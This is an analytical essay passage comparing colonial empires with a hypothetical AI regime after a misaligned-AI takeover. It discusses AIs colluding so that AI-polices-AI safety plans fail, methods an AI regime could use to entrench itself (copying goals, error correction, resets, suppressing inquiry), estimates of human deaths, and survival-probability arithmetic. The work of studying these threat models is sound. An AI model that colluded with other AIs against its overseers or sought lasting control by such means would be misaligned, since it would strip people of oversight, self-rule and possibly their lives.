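AI systems might also cooperate with each other against people. In the interview with Patel, Shulman warns that many safety plans rely on some AIs to police others, and that these plans would fail if all the AIs wanted a takeover and acted at the same moment. The AIs would then have to divide what they had taken, as European powers did repeatedly. Spain and Portugal agreed in 1494 on a line dividing the lands they were discovering. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, European governments set rules for claiming African territory without inviting any African rulers.

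Agreements among empires eventually broke down, which gave colonized peoples new opportunities, but agreements among AIs might not break down. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that two powers could bind themselves to a treaty indefinitely by building all their military and police AIs to uphold it and inspecting each other's systems to make sure. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, a balance of power could last even without a treaty. People might then live under several AI rulers, none of which had any reason to arm another's subjects.

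A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the paper, objected that several long-lived institutions with conflicting values would fight and evolve, leaving the future no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. This is a good objection to the idea that everything would become fixed, but it is less encouraging for people, because AIs that spent resources on humans would probably be at a disadvantage when competing with other AIs.

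### Changes of ruler

Eleven kings ruled Spain during the 300 years it held Mexico, and none of their deaths freed the colony. Charles II died childless in 1700, which set off a long European war over who should succeed him. Spain's American empire passed almost intact to a French prince, whose descendants later raised the taxes that helped provoke the revolt of Túpac Amaru. The Portuguese dictator António Salazar lost power after falling ill in 1968, but his successor continued the colonial wars in Africa.

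These cases fit Sandberg's estimate that dictators would not last much longer if they never aged. The gradual replacement of everyone below the ruler may matter more than the ruler's own aging. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that generational change continually alters prevailing views in democracies, and it can affect dictatorships too. Most of the Portuguese captains who overthrew the government in 1974 were born after Salazar came to power, and they were tired of fighting for the empire they had inherited from him.

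AI systems would not have to hand power to a younger generation. MacAskill illustrates this by imagining that Stalin could copy his own mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Without outside interference, such a regime might never have ended.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out, however, that copies of a human mind could come into conflict, because each would care about its own happiness. A government made up entirely of Stalins would have been especially prone to such conflict. AI copies could also fight if each wanted high scores or resources for itself, but they would have much less reason to if they all wanted the same state of the world.

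A ruling AI might still create successors by building more capable systems. It would then face the problem AI developers face now, which is how to ensure that a system smarter than its makers shares their goals. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests improving systems in small steps, with many slightly weaker AIs checking each decision of a stronger one. A cautious regime could also stop improving its AI.

But the paper sets aside whether a stable regime would be possible after a takeover by misaligned AI. That is a large gap for anyone using the paper to argue that such a takeover would be permanent. A misaligned AI exists because its developers failed to control its goals, and it might also fail to control the goals of its successors. It would have some advantages over its developers, since it could study itself closely and wouldn't have to hurry if it had no rivals. If it failed anyway, people would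 probably come under the rule of another AI.

### New technologies and ideas

Spanish officials tried hard to keep dangerous ideas out of the Americas. In 1793 Antonio Nariño, a wealthy creole in Bogotá, secretly printed a translation of revolutionary France's Declaration of the Rights of Man. The authorities sentenced him to ten years' imprisonment in Africa, but he escaped on the way and later led one of the region's first independent governments. The ideas threatened Spain because they appealed to creoles who had money, offices and military commands.

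An AI regime would have less to fear from human opinion. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a regime would have little reason to censor anyone else if all its essential supporters were reliably loyal AI systems. New inventions would also stop upsetting the balance of power if there were eventually no major technologies left to invent.

AI rule might be more vulnerable to a change in the AI's own opinions, since its goals might depend on what it read or thought about, as people's do. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a regime worried about this could keep its systems away from arguments that might change their goals, or even stop philosophical inquiry completely. The paper also allows that institutions that kept thinking about ethics might all come to behave in similar ways, for instance if there are moral truths to discover. An AI that stayed curious about ethics might therefore come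 to treat people better, but only if it cared about getting ethics right in the first place.

MacAskill raises the opposite possibility, that the ruler might change its subjects' minds. He expects the population of a future dictatorship to support it sincerely, because the regime will have designed most of that population. He is thinking mainly of artificial minds, but adds that people could probably choose the preferences of their biological children too. An AI that could choose human children's preferences would achieve what the boarding schools attempted.

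### What sympathy secured under colonial rule

Colonizers belonged to the same species as the people they ruled, could feel sympathy for them, and sometimes shared their religion. Bartolomé de las Casas held native workers before he became the most famous defender of native people. His lobbying helped bring about the New Laws of 1542, which the crown partly withdrew after its colonists rebelled. Early in his campaign he had also proposed importing enslaved Africans to spare native people, a proposal he later regretted.

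The campaign against abuses in the Congo went further. King Leopold II of Belgium ran the territory as his private property from 1885, and his agents used murder and mutilation to make people collect rubber. E. D. Morel, a shipping clerk who had noticed that ships brought rubber from the Congo but carried mostly guns and ammunition there, helped build an international movement against Leopold. In 1908 the Belgian state took the Congo from him. The worst abuses declined, but Belgium ruled for another 52 years.

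In both cases, sympathy improved the treatment of some people without giving them self-rule. Many of the colonizers who cared most about native people also wanted to remake them. For example, many supporters of the boarding schools thought they were helping.

### Whether an AI might care slightly about people

Soares's essay is about an AI that does not care about people. He argues that such an AI would kill them because it could use the energy in living things and because its machines might block out the sun. It could mine asteroids and still consume life on Earth.

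Christiano also thinks billions of deaths are reasonably likely, but puts the chance nearer to 50% than 99%. Killing everyone might increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion or a trillion, and keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. Even a tiny preference for human survival could therefore outweigh the gain from killing people. A trillionth of humanity's resources would be about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on goals that most people hardly care about.

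Christiano and Soares disagree about whether an AI would have such a preference. Christiano thinks that minds acquire preferences in messy ways, and that an AI could easily come to care a little about the civilization that made it. He also argues that humans, the only highly intelligent species we know, care somewhat about creatures too weak to affect them. Soares replies that making an AI care even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He adds that it might prefer an improved imitation of humanity to humanity itself.

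Christiano makes a strong argument that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources, but a weaker one that an AI would want to spare them. The evidence for the second comes from humans, a single species that evolved by raising children and living in groups. But developers train AI on human writing and reward it for appearing kind, so complete indifference is far from certain.

*Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains how things could go badly for humans even if an AI cared slightly about them. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise edit the parts it disliked. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever, or grant wishes so carelessly that one person could wish everyone dead. The supplement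 concludes that only a narrow range of ways to care about people would lead to a good future. This is a convincing reason to doubt that survivors would flourish, but people do survive in many of its examples.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives numerical estimates for this dispute. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared about people or because another party, such as an alien civilization, would reward them for it. But a small motive would not protect people from dying during the takeover, and it might also fail if the AIs were impatient or racing each other. Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that everyone would die, and that if humanity survived, about 35% of people would die on average. The expected toll is therefore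 about half of all people.

These are one person's rough guesses, and other people's differ widely. A commenter on the notes puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. John Clark Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, with less chance of anything in between. Levin thinks industrial growth is unlikely to kill people while they do nothing, because they would fight back.

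An AI that cared only slightly about people would at best keep them alive. Greenblatt notes that it could let the oceans boil and keep people alive in a shelter, which would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. Self-rule might be harder to get than survival or a preserved Earth, because free people could build another AI to challenge the first. A commenter on Soares's essay observes that an AI would not need to kill people to prevent this, since it would easily have the resources for several AI guards per person. People could then survive for a very long time without regaining any political power.

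Patel asked Shulman whether humans living alongside much more capable AI would resemble an endangered species. Shulman preferred to compare a well-aligned AI to a legal guardian, who is supposed to serve the interests of the person in their care. He said conservation has a different aim, since conservationists do not feed hungry wild animals or find them mates. An AI that cared only slightly about people would probably be closer to a conservationist than to a guardian.

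### The arithmetic of lasting rule

People who could neither overthrow an AI regime nor persuade it to change might still outlast it. Their chances would depend on its hazard rate, which is the chance that it falls in a given year. If this rate is a constant *h*, the chance that the regime survives for *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*, and it has even odds of lasting about 0.69 / *h* years.

| Yearly chance of falling | Even odds of lasting | Chance of lasting 300 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
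|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 5% | Effectively zero |
| 0.23% | 300 years | 50% | Effectively zero |
| 0.07% | 1,000 years | 81% | Effectively zero |
| 0.00007% | 1 million years | 99.98% | 50% |

The claim that AI rule would be permanent is far stronger than the claim that it would outlast the Spanish empire. Spain held Mexico for 300 years. If regimes had a 1% chance of falling each year, only about one in twenty would last that long. To have even odds of lasting a million years, an AI regime would need a yearly chance of falling about 14,000 times lower.

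But nobody would know the hazard rate in advance, and this uncertainty strengthens the pessimistic argument. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI regime could never fall and a 90% chance that it has a 1% chance of falling each year. The chance that it lasts a million years is then about 10%, almost entirely because it might be unable to fall. If it were still standing after 300 years, the chance that it could never fall would have risen to about 69%.

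### How an AI could lower the rate

Copying is the most obvious method. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain that a regime could store its goals, or whole AI minds, in many places and replace any lost copy. Computers can also correct errors by comparing copies. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of damage, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. With eleven copies, the chance falls below one in two billion.

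Natural disasters would not be much of a threat to an AI regime. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate by Ord that natural risks have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending human civilization this century. At that rate, roughly one in a million a year, a civilization would have even odds of lasting nearly 700,000 years. An AI regime could last longer, because its machines would not catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust blocked the sun.

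The calculation about copies only works if the copies fail independently. Identical AIs would tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, and error correction can't detect a mistake that every copy makes. An AI also has to keep learning to govern, and learning might gradually change its goals. It may define a goal using concepts that it later finds to be confused, much as a law protecting "the four elements" would become unclear once chemists discovered oxygen.

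*AGI and Lock-in* proposes several remedies. The regime could frequently reset its systems to an earlier state, or run an unchanged copy of the original AI to judge difficult cases. It could present the evidence to several copies in different orders and check whether they agreed. It could also halt technological progress to avoid new situations. These precautions are sensible, but a regime that used all of them would be slow to adapt, and the original AI might judge poorly in circumstances it had never encountered.

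Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cannot rule out every source of drift, and they wonder whether a highly centralized world would be more vulnerable to a single devastating hack. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years if it met no aliens.

No experience could confirm this. To be 95% confident from observation alone that a regime's hazard rate was below 0.00007%, someone would have to watch such regimes for a combined four million years or more without seeing one fall. Written history covers about five thousand years. The case for extreme stability therefore rests entirely on reasoning about how AI systems would work, and many engineering failures have happened in ways nobody had thought of. But empires fell for reasons we mostly understand, and an AI might avoid those.

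### Whether rule can strengthen itself

MacAskill thinks past upheaval gives us little reason to expect more. A ball on a roulette wheel moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. He expects AI to settle much about the future in a similar way, though not everything. He thinks uncertainty about how good the future will be will probably shrink by about a third this century.

He also argues that a regime need not be very stable at first. A world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, then forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

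Suppose a regime has a 5% chance of falling in its first ten years, 5% in the next twenty, and 5% in each later period, with every period twice as long as the one before. Seventeen such periods take more than a million years, and the regime has about a 42% chance of surviving them all, though it would still fall eventually. If it could also halve its chance of falling with each new period, it would have about a 90% chance of lasting forever.

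Colonial governments also tried to strengthen themselves this way. Spain built up its bureaucracy after the conquest, and Britain sent more soldiers to India after 1857. But Strang found that old colonies were about as likely to break away as young ones, so these efforts apparently did not make colonial rule more secure over time. Empires also faced improving rivals and had to win over each new generation of officials and soldiers. An AI regime with no rivals and no generational turnover might succeed where they failed, but MacAskill's argument depends on AI regimes actually lacking both.

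The economist Robin Hanson criticized an earlier version of MacAskill's argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). Hanson says the argument requires one power to keep its values stable and impose them everywhere, and that the only scenario that comes close is a single AI improving itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind. He doubts that this will happen. MacAskill's later paper answers that a small lead could grow into a decisive one, and that individual countries could lock in their own institutions without ruling the world. Hanson's objection has less force after a takeover, since the AIs would by definition hold decisive power, though several might share it.

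Hanson adds that even a power that dominated the Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. That would be too late to help almost anyone who lived under its rule. Tlaxcala's experience with Cortés is also a reason not to expect much from powerful strangers who arrive to fight one's enemies.

### Time under AI rule

Political change might also happen faster under AI rule. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the events of the last hundred years happening in ten. After the European empires dissolved, thirty newly independent states would form within a year. If AI politics ran ten times as fast as human politics, a regime with even odds of lasting 69 years at the old pace would have even odds of lasting about seven. The early years of AI rule could therefore be unstable.

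People might not be able to take advantage of this, because their thinking and organizing would not speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to living through a century of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A crisis among AI systems might be over before people had agreed on how to respond.

People would also have to survive until the regime fell. If each year the regime has a chance *f* of falling and its human subjects have a chance *d* of dying out, both constant and small, the chance that they outlast it is about *f* / (*f* + *d*). If both yearly chances are 0.1%, their chance of outlasting the regime is 50%. If dying out were ten times as likely as the regime's fall, it would be 9%. Some native societies in Brazil died out before Portuguese rule ended in 1822.
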